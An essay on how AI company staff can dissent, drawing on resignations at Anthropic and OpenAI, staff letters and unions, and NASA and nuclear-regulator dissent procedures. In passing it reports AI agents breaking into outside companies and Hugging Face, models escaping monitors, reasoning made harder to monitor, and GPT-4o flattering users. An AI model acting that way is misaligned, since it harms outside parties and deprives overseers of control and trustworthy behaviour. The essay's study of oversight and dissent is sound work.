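*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, compares how people respond to a failing organisation, either by leaving (exit) or by trying to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Voice is also more effective when managers know that the speaker could leave. Refusing a single task lies between exit and voice, because the engineer withdraws her work from one decision but keeps her job.

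| Choice | What the company loses | What the engineer keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and object | Nothing at first | Her access to evidence and the chance to object again | Managers can ignore her |
| Refuse one task | Her work on the restart | The same, if the company does not dismiss her | It stops nothing if others can easily do the task |
| Resign quietly | All her future work | Freedom from taking part | Managers may never learn why she left |
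| Resign and explain in public | Her work, and perhaps its reputation and some recruits | Freedom to speak, within her duties of confidentiality | She can do it only once |

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so an organization loses its strongest critics. This could happen among the ten specialists before a restart. Suppose three of them are worried. If they refuse together, they can stop the restart. But if they resign one at a time, in May, June and July, and the company replaces each with someone willing, it always has at least eight people who will do the work, and the restart goes ahead without the three taking part.

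That is a strong reason to stay. An engineer who stays can also notice that a test missed part of the system and spend her time improving safeguards. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave. The Irish Times reports that she urged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks companies listen partly because they fear their staff will conclude they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

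But an engineer can use the same argument to justify staying forever, since there will always be another decision to influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, believing they did more good there. Their superiors could give a known dissenter a regular turn to speak and then discount what he said. Unvested shares also give an engineer a financial reason to stay. She can guard against staying too long by deciding beforehand what would make her leave, and by asking herself every few months whether anything she said has changed a decision.

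Thezvi argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who help build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. That is reasonable for someone who trains more powerful models, but less so for someone who builds the monitors that catch them escaping.

Hirschman also saw that leaving does not always get people away from a problem. A customer who dislikes a shop can go to another, but an engineer who resigns over a dangerous AI system can still be harmed by it, so she has a reason to keep speaking out after she leaves.

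### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but stresses that he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers saw the danger clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. By resigning, Coxon in effect rejected the replaceability argument.

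Jacob Coxon's complaint was mostly about the future. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected competition to make companies cut corners. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He wanted more coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He was not discussing a particular system that a company had stopped and planned to bring back.

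Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes it harder to argue that he exaggerated the power of his employer's technology to promote it, though it does not show that he was right.

Many colleagues welcomed what Coxon had done. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to The Irish Times, and called it a good thing. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that the danger was real, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger stayed at the company. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about what someone in their position should do.

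Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, according to an Associated Press report that Mint cites. Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development. That week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it.

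The timing suggests the resignation helped, but it was not the only cause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and more than a thousand employees had already signed a letter about the pace of development. Coxon's influence was easier to see in Washington. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Thezvi quotes the campaigner Nate Soares, who had planned to meet one member of Congress and ended up answering questions from about six.

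Anthropic could presumably hire another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's departure probably did little to slow its work directly. It mattered because his posts reached a huge audience and colleagues confirmed what he said. The same thezvi article reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His team could probably carry on without him too, but on Parfit's account, that would not make it pointless for him to stop contributing.

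### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

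Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds problems and strengthens the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. A company that also switches the system off after each failure will switch it back on after each repair. An engineer could find each repair convincing and still think that the company should not keep relying on repairs, and tests on the latest repair would not address that objection.

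He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes two urgent changes he proposed: companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

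In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson calls his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He blamed a culture in which people were too confident of solving problems as they arose. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that he thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. That helps explain why someone who knew OpenAI's procedures might expect to do more good by leaving. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

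OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so several times in 2026, which fairly answers anyone who thinks it never stops. Robinson argued that OpenAI relies on finding failures first.

Neither Constantin nor Mint quotes a colleague's reaction, and any change that followed Robinson's resignation is hard to identify. Thezvi notes in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI was allowing some outside evaluators to work inside the company, but Altman had promised that in September, before Robinson left. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, the same week Robinson resigned, but the published reports do not link the two.

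### What a resignation can tell outsiders

Earlier resignations varied in how much outsiders could learn from them. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026, warning in a letter that the world was in peril. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls the letter cryptic and notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Readers could do little with his warning. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over concerns that readers could look into, namely its plans for advertising and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users.

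Daniel Kokotajlo exposed an even more specific problem when he left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI had required people who left to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. The practice had existed since at least 2019, according to the forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the terms to a journalist, and OpenAI soon said it would not enforce the agreements. An engineer who resigns over a restart would similarly do more good by identifying the missing test than by saying she has lost confidence in the company, provided that identifying it doesn't break a legitimate duty of confidentiality.

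### Letters, coalitions and unions

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was meant to solve this problem for companies. Its signers accepted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter had 1,224 signers from frontier companies the day after it appeared, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

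The signers asked only for the means to slow down later, so they didn't have to believe that anyone should slow down yet. That probably helps explain why so many people signed and why the companies supported the letter. None of the signers promised to refuse any work, so the letter could not stop a restart as three of the ten specialists could. But it showed each signer that many others had similar worries, and a specialist needs to know that before she can count on two colleagues to refuse with her.

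Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in the week Coxon resigned. Its organisers want stronger safeguards and want to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. No published account credits the coalition with delaying or changing a restart.

Scott Alexander's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests how staff could answer the claim that a rival would do it anyway. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. The researchers could ask an organisation of Anthropic's employees whether it would strike if Anthropic tried. If it would, neither company would need to fear the other getting ahead.

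Alexander thinks a dozen top researchers who threatened to leave could make their company negotiate, because so few people have their skills. He admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, and that the agreement in his example might be only borderline legal. American law also protects strikes over working conditions better than strikes over dangers to the public. Still, his proposal treats the rival's behaviour as changeable, while the replaceability argument treats it as fixed.

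Google's staff have had mixed results in opposing military work. In 2018, they campaigned against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse all classified military work, according to Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. Google made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. After Google left Project Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, carried on the work. The 2018 campaign changed what Google did, which was much of what the staff wanted, but it did not stop the military from using the technology.

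The most effective staff letter in the industry sought instead to reinstate a chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within a week. The employees had a single demand, and they could leave together because Microsoft had promised them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt.

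The board had safety reasons for dismissing Altman. According to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, it had found that he was not forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button", though he later signed the letter. The employees may have been right that the board handled the dismissal badly, but they used their collective power to overrule the people responsible for supervising the chief executive. Staff can use the same power to stop a dangerous restart or to force through one that a board has blocked.

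### Whether researchers have the right to steer policy

The 2023 letter helps explain why some people object to researchers' growing influence. Voters did not choose them, and the few with the most bargaining power are extremely well paid and may have little in common with the people their decisions affect. Curi reported on 2 October 2026 that any deal the companies made with one another or with the government would also have to satisfy their top scientists. Researchers had already complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

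Policymakers in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies opposed some proposed regulations and then supported others. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Officials who want a quick agreement have an obvious reason to dislike a company whose staff argue with it, but the companies' inconsistency is a problem for anyone writing a law.

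The usual reply, that voters did not choose the executives either, is only partly right. A chief executive has legal authority to run the company, and a board can remove him, so he has a better claim than a group of researchers to make its ordinary decisions. But neither he nor the researchers have a special right to decide how much danger the public should accept. Coxon's objection that the race to superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" applies to decisions by staff as well as by executives.

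Executives also try to shape public policy. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under it, the government could stop a company from training a model only by proving an imminent risk to a federal court. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. If his description is accurate, the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted the training to stay stopped. Researchers who opposed such a bill would be trying to influence policy, as their employer already was, but with less money and probably less access to lawmakers.

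Kate Andrias, a law professor, argues that workers closest to AI should have a voice because they can see risks before regulators and the public do. That is a good reason to listen to them about faults and dangers, but a weaker one on questions such as how to divide the benefits of AI, where being close to the technology helps little.

Refusing to take part also needs less justification than directing others. A specialist who will not help restart a system is making a decision about her own work, even if two colleagues join her and the system stays off. But users and other staff may need the system and had no say in the refusal, so the three specialists owe them their reasons and a clear statement of what would change their minds. Researchers who threaten to leave unless their company supports a particular law are asking for more than control over their own work. They should be willing to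 defend the law in public, where people without an AI company salary to bargain with can respond.

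## How organisations can take dissent into a decision

According to OpenAI employees, one team discussed GPT-4o's flattery on Slack before the release, although the company later wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged it. An objection can be well known in one part of an organisation and still not reach the people making the decision, because nobody is responsible for passing it on. NASA and the American nuclear regulator have both created procedures for doing this, and their records show how well such procedures work.

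### Six forms of dissent

The table lists the forms roughly in order of how much power they give an objector over a decision, from least to most.

| Form | Who hears it | Must anyone answer? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal objection | A colleague or manager | No | The listener does not pass it on |
| Anonymous report | A hotline or compliance office | Often, but the reporter may never learn the result | Investigators cannot easily ask her questions, or colleagues guess who she is |
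| Recorded dissent | The decision-maker, and anyone who later reads the file | Yes, if the procedure is a good one | The decision-maker writes a formal reply and changes nothing |
| Appeal to a higher level | Managers above the one who decided | Yes | They back their subordinate, or the decision takes effect first |
| Stop authority | Everyone, because the work halts | Yes, the people who want to proceed | The holder is afraid to use it |
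| Access to an outside regulator | A government body | It depends on the law | The regulator lacks the evidence, staff or power to act |

Giving dissenters more power is not always better. A recorded dissent cannot block a restart, but one anxious person with stop authority may block a good one, because of the unilateralist's curse. Anonymity also has limits in a small team, since a detailed report about gaps in a barrier's tests will identify the engineer who wrote it if she was the only one who tested that barrier.

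POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of American government agencies, distinguishes reporting channels, which make sure that leaders know about a disagreement, from resolution channels, which investigate the disputed issue and reach a conclusion. Resolution channels exist mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical. An investigator can find out whether anyone tested a particular escape route, but cannot settle in the same way whether a company may expose strangers to a 1 in 200 risk. For moral doubt, the most a procedure can usually offer is a hearing and a reasoned reply.

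### The foam on Discovery's tank

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA removed the part of the tank that had shed it. On the next mission, in July 2005, a one-pound piece came off another part of the tank, and NASA removed that part too, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006).

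The most worrying remaining foam was on the ice/frost ramps, which covered 37 metal brackets on the tank to keep ice off them. Engineers had found cracks under the thick foam there. They designed a replacement, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little in similar conditions, Spaceflight Now reports. NASA decided to fly the old ramps a few more times while engineers worked on something better.

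The largest piece of foam NASA knew to have come off one of these ramps weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one of these could destroy a shuttle if it came off at the worst moment from the worst place. NASA's engineers therefore rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably do catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. Discovery's next flight, STS-121, would be the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA had formally rated an unacceptable risk.

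### Two votes against the launch

The flight readiness review lasted two days and ended on 17 June 2006. About 250 people filled the room, and others followed from overflow rooms. When Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, polled the review board, everyone was in favour of launching except Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer.

NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that shared their view that the risk was unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". But the office in charge of the tank was willing to fly if a redesign followed as soon as possible. At the press conference, recorded in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), Gerstenmaier said it would be wrong to describe the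 argument as engineers against managers.

Each board member had to sign a certificate containing the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". O'Connor and Scolese crossed out the words and wrote their own (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" but would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station. O'Connor also recorded a no-go, but added that he concurred with proceeding and would not appeal against NASA administrator Michael Griffin's decision to accept the risk.

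The notes make more sense as answers to two questions: whether the ramps met the standard that O'Connor's and Scolese's offices existed to defend, and whether NASA could fly anyway. Both men thought the ramps failed the standard, but they accepted that someone with wider responsibilities could decide to fly, and that he had done so knowing their objections. *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006) still maintained that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight, but agreed that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

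O'Connor later explained why he did not appeal. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended this review, heard the argument and formally accepted the risk. O'Connor also thought the ramps were "just barely" in the unacceptable range, and that the danger was much more to the vehicle than to the people in it. He had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision went to the highest level.

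According to Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch*, the two could have made one last private appeal to Griffin but chose not to. Ten years earlier, O'Connor had quit as head of the shuttle programme over a reorganisation that he believed would endanger crews, and he said he was nowhere near quitting this time. His earlier resignation makes it less likely that he gave way out of timidity.

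### Griffin's reasons for overruling them

Griffin gave his reasons in public on the day of the decision. He first pointed out that NASA had flown the ramps 114 times and that they had caused neither of its two shuttle losses. He did not believe that a disaster was probable over the 16 or so remaining flights. He conceded that the models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown, and took this as a sign that NASA did not fully understand the foam.

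He also wanted any new ramp to be an improvement, because engineers on other programmes had been confident in changes that made things worse. NASA (2006) repeated this argument in a fact sheet after the flight, warning that an untested change could add uncertainty instead of reducing risk. Gerstenmaier added that new cameras on Discovery might show how the foam came off, which would help the designers.

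Griffin's most important reason was that falling foam would not stop a shuttle from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could inspect the damage, try to repair it, or wait in the space station for the shuttle Atlantis or a Russian capsule. Without these options, he said, he would have had to think harder about putting a crew on board. He accepted a risk to the programme. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and NASA needed it to finish the station, but he would not wish to keep flying it after another major accident.

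The rescue plan was weaker than it sounded. NASA would have had no time to change the ramps on Atlantis's tank, so a rescue crew would have launched with the same fault that had just damaged Discovery. O'Connor admitted it would be a tough call. The retirement date could explain why NASA was willing to run a risk, but it was not evidence that the risk was small.

Griffin said the two dissenters had agreed that this reasoning eased their concerns, but he admitted that the review had not been unanimous. "Advisors advise", he said, and the administrator has to decide. He added that NASA would not need an administrator if it flew only when everyone was content. He said he had not tried to sway anyone and wanted to hear about any flaw in his logic.

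### What the safe landing proves

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. A safe landing was very likely even if the engineers' rating was right, so it does little to vindicate Griffin.

Suppose that "probable" means a 50% chance of catastrophic damage over 100 flights, and that the risk is the same on each flight. Then the risk r on a single flight satisfies

(1 − r)^100 = 0.5,

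so r is about 0.7%. Someone who started out undecided between this figure and one ten times smaller would hardly change her mind after one safe flight. Her confidence in the higher figure would fall from 50% to 49.8%.

The same sum shows that Griffin and the engineers disagreed less than they seemed to:

| Number of flights with the old ramps | Chance of catastrophic damage, at 0.7% a flight |
|---|---|
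| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 17 | 11% |
| 100 | 50% |

Griffin was right that a disaster was not probable over the flights he had left, and the engineers could also have been right about the risk over 100 flights. The flight record was weaker evidence than he thought, because even with a 0.7% risk per flight, there is about a 45% chance of 114 flights without a disaster.

An accident would have been much stronger evidence about the size of the risk. One catastrophic strike would have raised confidence in the higher figure from the same even odds to about 91%. But it would not have shown that the decision was wrong, since a 0.7% risk to an empty shuttle may be worth taking for a good enough purpose. The decision has to be judged by what NASA knew in June. The process was good by that test, because the person who decided had heard the objection from the objectors, answered it with reasons they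 could check, and planned to use the old design only a few times. Before the Challenger launch, the officials who made the final decision had not heard that engineers objected.

### NASA's procedure for formal dissent

STS-121 went well partly because the dissenters were two of the most senior people in the agency, sitting in the same room as the administrator. A junior engineer needs a route to that room. NASA (2023), in its governance handbook, gives staff three choices about a decision. They can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The third is for a substantive disagreement that matters enough to need a prompt decision from higher management. It works like this:

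1. The dissenter asks for her objection to go on the record and through the procedure.
2. She and the people she disagrees with write down the facts they agree on, and then each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
3. The two sides present their views together to the next level of management.
4. If the result does not satisfy her, she can appeal level by level, as far as the administrator.
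5. A manager who rejects a dissent while an appeal is pending must explain the decision to her and to the managers above.

The second step probably does the most good. People who have argued for weeks often discover that they agree about the facts but disagree about one assumption, or about how much risk is acceptable. This step also protects the dissenter from a manager who would summarise her view badly. However, the handbook requires "a clear and sound rationale", which may be hard for an engineer to give if she senses that something is wrong but cannot yet say what.

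NASA (2020) tightened the system in a memo. Its leaders rejected a team's proposal to let each NASA centre resolve its own dissents, because staff would have lost the right to take a disagreement to the top. Every dissent must now go at least two levels above the original decision, and each centre must keep a list of dissents and their outcomes. A centre's director can also ask for a faster ruling. The memo dropped the name "Dissenting Opinion" because NASA expects a dissent to be based on data.

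A second line of authority supports the procedure. After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended an engineering authority that did not depend on the shuttle programme for its funding. NASA now has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whom it appoints and pays separately from the projects they oversee. They must formally agree before a manager accepts a risk to safety or to the mission. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a presentation for staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center, also gives them the job of finding people who disagree, helping them through the process and trying to settle the matter before anyone has to file a formal dissent. Good mediation saves everybody time, but a technical authority who wants to avoid conflict could talk people out of filing.

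NASA's handbook also requires the people who will bear a safety risk, or their official spokesperson, to formally agree to it. Astronauts can do this, but the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 could not have, because nobody knew in advance who they would be. An AI company that copied NASA's procedure would need somebody to speak for such outsiders, or the record would contain only the views of people inside the company.

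The right of appeal also ends at the administrator, so it is little use against a policy that comes from above him. In July 2025, according to Flying, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator an open letter warning that changes dictated by the White House would have "dire" consequences. They called the letter a formal dissent, borrowing the name of an internal procedure.

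### The nuclear regulator and Diablo Canyon

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, gives its staff two formal procedures for challenging decisions they think are wrong. The non-concurrence process applies to documents the agency has not yet issued. An employee refuses to concur and gives reasons, and the case goes to a senior manager above the person who will sign the document (NRC, 2020). To challenge a position the agency already holds, an employee files a differing professional opinion with a programme manager. The manager passes it to the director of the office responsible, and an independent panel reviews it.

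Michael Peck used both. According to Power Magazine, he had spent five years as the NRC's top official at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported that three nearby faults could shake the site much harder than the earthquake assumed in the plant's safety analysis. The reactors must be able to shut down safely after that earthquake, so the report called the analysis into question.

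NRC staff concluded that the plant was safe to run because the new estimates of shaking were no higher than the levels in two earlier studies, which the plant had passed. Peck replied in his filing, NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, that the agency had never approved those studies for this purpose. One applied only to a different fault, and the other was not part of the plant's licence. Both also used methods that made the equipment look stronger than the licensed method did, so comparing the shaking alone could not show whether the equipment would pass under the licensed method.

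Peck asked the NRC to enforce the rules that required the reactors to shut down and stay off until the owner showed that the safety equipment could cope, or until the NRC formally approved an exception. His opinion identified no immediate or significant safety issue, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*. But new evidence had undermined the case for running the plant, and he thought the owner had to make that case again before relying on it.

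Peck filed his dissent in July 2013, after raising the issue through non-concurrence from 2012. More than a year later the reactors were still running. The Associated Press made the dispute public, and Utility Dive reported that Senator Barbara Boxer would hold hearings on why the filing had gone unanswered. The panel ruled against Peck, according to New Times. An email from Pedersen (2014), who managed the programme, confirms that the NRC made the case file public in September 2014.

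Peck had no reason to flatter the agency after losing, yet he acknowledged in *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon* (Peck, 2014) that it had carefully considered his recommendations. Outsiders can also read the file and judge who had the better argument, which they could not do for any of the AI restarts of 2026. The weakness of the procedure is that it is slow. If Peck was right, the plant operated outside the terms of its licence throughout the review. A procedure that takes a year can correct a standing policy, but an engineer who objects to a restart next week needs an answer before it happens.

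### Use, success and reprisals

Few agencies publish enough to show whether their dissent channels work. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy or led to its serious reconsideration. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* credits the NRC for publishing how often staff use its channel, what they dissent about, how the agency resolves the cases and what staff think of the process. It adds that the channel still has a bad reputation.

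An NRC study, released as part of *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that employees' perceptions of reprisal may stop them from raising concerns, but its data did not conclusively show that reprisal was widespread. Lochbaum (2018) draws a harsher conclusion from the same study in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. He was a longstanding critic of the agency, but the study's author had run its dissent programmes for many years.

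The two readings are hard to reconcile using the published figures, because the NRC blacked out the answers of people who had filed dissents. So few of them had taken part in the survey that readers might have identified them from the statistics. Blacking out the answers was a reasonable way to protect them, but it removed the most useful evidence.

The study also explains why what staff believe about reprisals can matter more than whether they happen. Suppose an employee files a dissent and her manager then cancels her training for an unrelated reason. She may think it was a punishment and tell her colleagues, and some of them will keep quiet next time. A promise not to retaliate cannot prevent this. It would help more if managers had to record a reason for any adverse decision about someone who had recently dissented, and if somebody outside the team checked it.

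### A dissent on the night before a restart

An AI company would have to go through NASA's steps much faster. In our invented example, the evaluator who tested the repaired barrier asks at six in the evening for her dissent to go on the record. By seven, she and her manager have agreed on three facts: the barrier held in all 400 tests, nobody has tested the software server, and the agent will be able to write to that server when it restarts at nine in the morning. They still disagree about whether this gap justifies delaying the restart by a day.

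Their page then goes to the executive who approves the restart and to someone above him. The executive can order the tests, restart the agent without access to the server, or go ahead as planned and write down why. The whole process might take two hours. If he goes ahead and the agent misuses the server, the record will show what he knew. Even if nothing happens, the next evaluator can learn from the record that the route needs testing.

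How far up the organisation such a page would go depends on the company. At OpenAI, it would have to reach the board before anyone could overrule the chief executive. At Anthropic, a dissent about the reasoning in a Risk Report could naturally go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, an outsider cannot tell who would make the final decision on an appeal. None of the three companies' frameworks has a separate procedure for restoring a system, so none has a specific rule that a restart must wait until open objections are resolved.

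An engineer should read her company's policy on reporting concerns, and its separate rules on who approves a model, before she needs them. She should find out whether she can report anonymously, whether the investigator works for the manager she is complaining about, and whether she can reach the board without that manager's permission. Protection against reprisal is more useful if it also covers people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. But even a policy that offers all of this won't help before a restart if the investigation begins only once the system is running.

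### Delay, tactics and absorption

A formal dissent procedure can save time, provided that it ends, though managers may fear that it will slow everything down. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" for disputes that drag on without a decision. They include the case in which someone delays a project by threatening to file a dissent, but in their account churn most often occurs when a manager accepts a risk, people keep arguing about it, and nobody files the dissent that would force a resolution.

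An automatic hold would cause more delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company restarts a system every month, and that each of 20 engineers has a 5% chance of objecting even when a restart is sound. At least one of them will object to about 64% of the sound restarts (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64), or roughly eight a year. If every objection stopped the restart for three weeks, the company would lose about 160 days a year. With a two-day limit, it would lose about 15. A time limit reduces the delay without making it harder to object. When the limit runs out, a senior person can either extend the hold or lift it and give reasons.

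Some people will also use the procedure tactically, to slow a rival team or to protect themselves from blame. NASA's requirement for agreed facts and a clear rationale deters this to some extent. But motive is a poor reason to dismiss a dissent, because a resentful engineer can still be right about an untested server. A reviewer should ask whether the claim is true and how much it matters. If an engineer repeatedly files weak dissents, managers can deal with that separately, after answering each one.

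The most serious objection to a dissent procedure is that it can record an engineer's concerns without affecting the decision. The system goes back on as planned, and she may feel that she has done her duty and stop pressing. Before STS-121, both men recorded a no-go, and Discovery still flew with the same ramps. Their dissent did move the decision from the shuttle programme to the head of the agency, who then had to defend it in public. NASA already had a team working on a new ramp, so that work cannot be credited entirely to the dissenters.

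One way to detect absorption is to look at many cases together. If a company has received 30 formal dissents and none has changed anything, either all 30 were mistaken or the procedure does not work. Even if only one dissent in ten deserved to succeed, the chance that a working procedure would reject all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. A high success rate does not prove that the procedure works either, because frightened staff may file only when they are certain to win. Judging the procedure would require knowing how many dissents staff filed, how many changed a decision, how long the answers took, and how many of the people who filed them still worked there two years later.

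## Where dissent ends and misconduct begins

A company can answer an engineer's dissent properly and then dismiss her for something else, such as breaking its rules on sensitive information. She may have broken them, but the rules may be so broad that most of her colleagues break them too, and the company may have checked only her. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the company singled her out, and neither can colleagues who are deciding whether to raise the next concern.

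### What a company may protect

AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and describing an unrepaired gap in a network barrier would help attackers. Design secrets can also matter for safety, because rivals who learn that a model works better when it hides more of its reasoning may copy the idea.

An engineer can be entitled to tell a regulator that a restart is premature and still commit misconduct by posting a diagram of the weakness that concerns her online. Whether she committed misconduct depends on what information she took or shared, and with whom, rather than on her objection to the restart. She can be right about the danger and still have committed a breach, so the two questions need separate answers.

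Rules on sharing information usually cover far more than dangerous secrets, which makes them easy to enforce selectively. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 safety researchers have discussed their work with outsiders on an unapproved app. The company checks the phones of its five loudest critics, finds such discussions on three of them, and dismisses those three. All three broke a sensible rule, but a check of five researchers chosen at random would probably have found about three offenders too. The company has in effect used the researchers' opinions to decide whom to punish.

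### Five tests

The comparison with the other 57 people tests whether enforcement was consistent. It is probably the most informative test, because it shows what happened to people who did the same thing without objecting.

A second test is whether the company gave written reasons. An engineer can answer a specific accusation, such as "On 14 September you sent this file to this person, against this rule", but not a vague one like "you broke our trust". A company may have good grounds for keeping its reasons from the public, but those grounds rarely apply to the person it is dismissing.

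The timing of a dismissal can wrongly suggest retaliation. If an engineer raises a concern every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one. It helps more to ask what prompted the investigation and whether managers had tolerated the same conduct before she objected.

Proportion means comparing the penalty with the harm and the intent. Opening the wrong email by accident might deserve a warning, while selling model weights would deserve much worse than dismissal. The last test is independent review of the evidence by someone who does not report to the managers the engineer criticised. This is especially useful when the evidence has to stay secret.

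A company can fail some of these tests without acting in bad faith, because lawyers often advise employers to say as little as possible. Managers can also have mixed motives, responding to a real breach while being relieved to lose a critic.

### Exit agreements, the Right to Warn and Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI's history with its staff affects how people interpret its later dismissals. The exit agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo helped expose in May 2024 forbade departing employees from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed.

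The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). They thought ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

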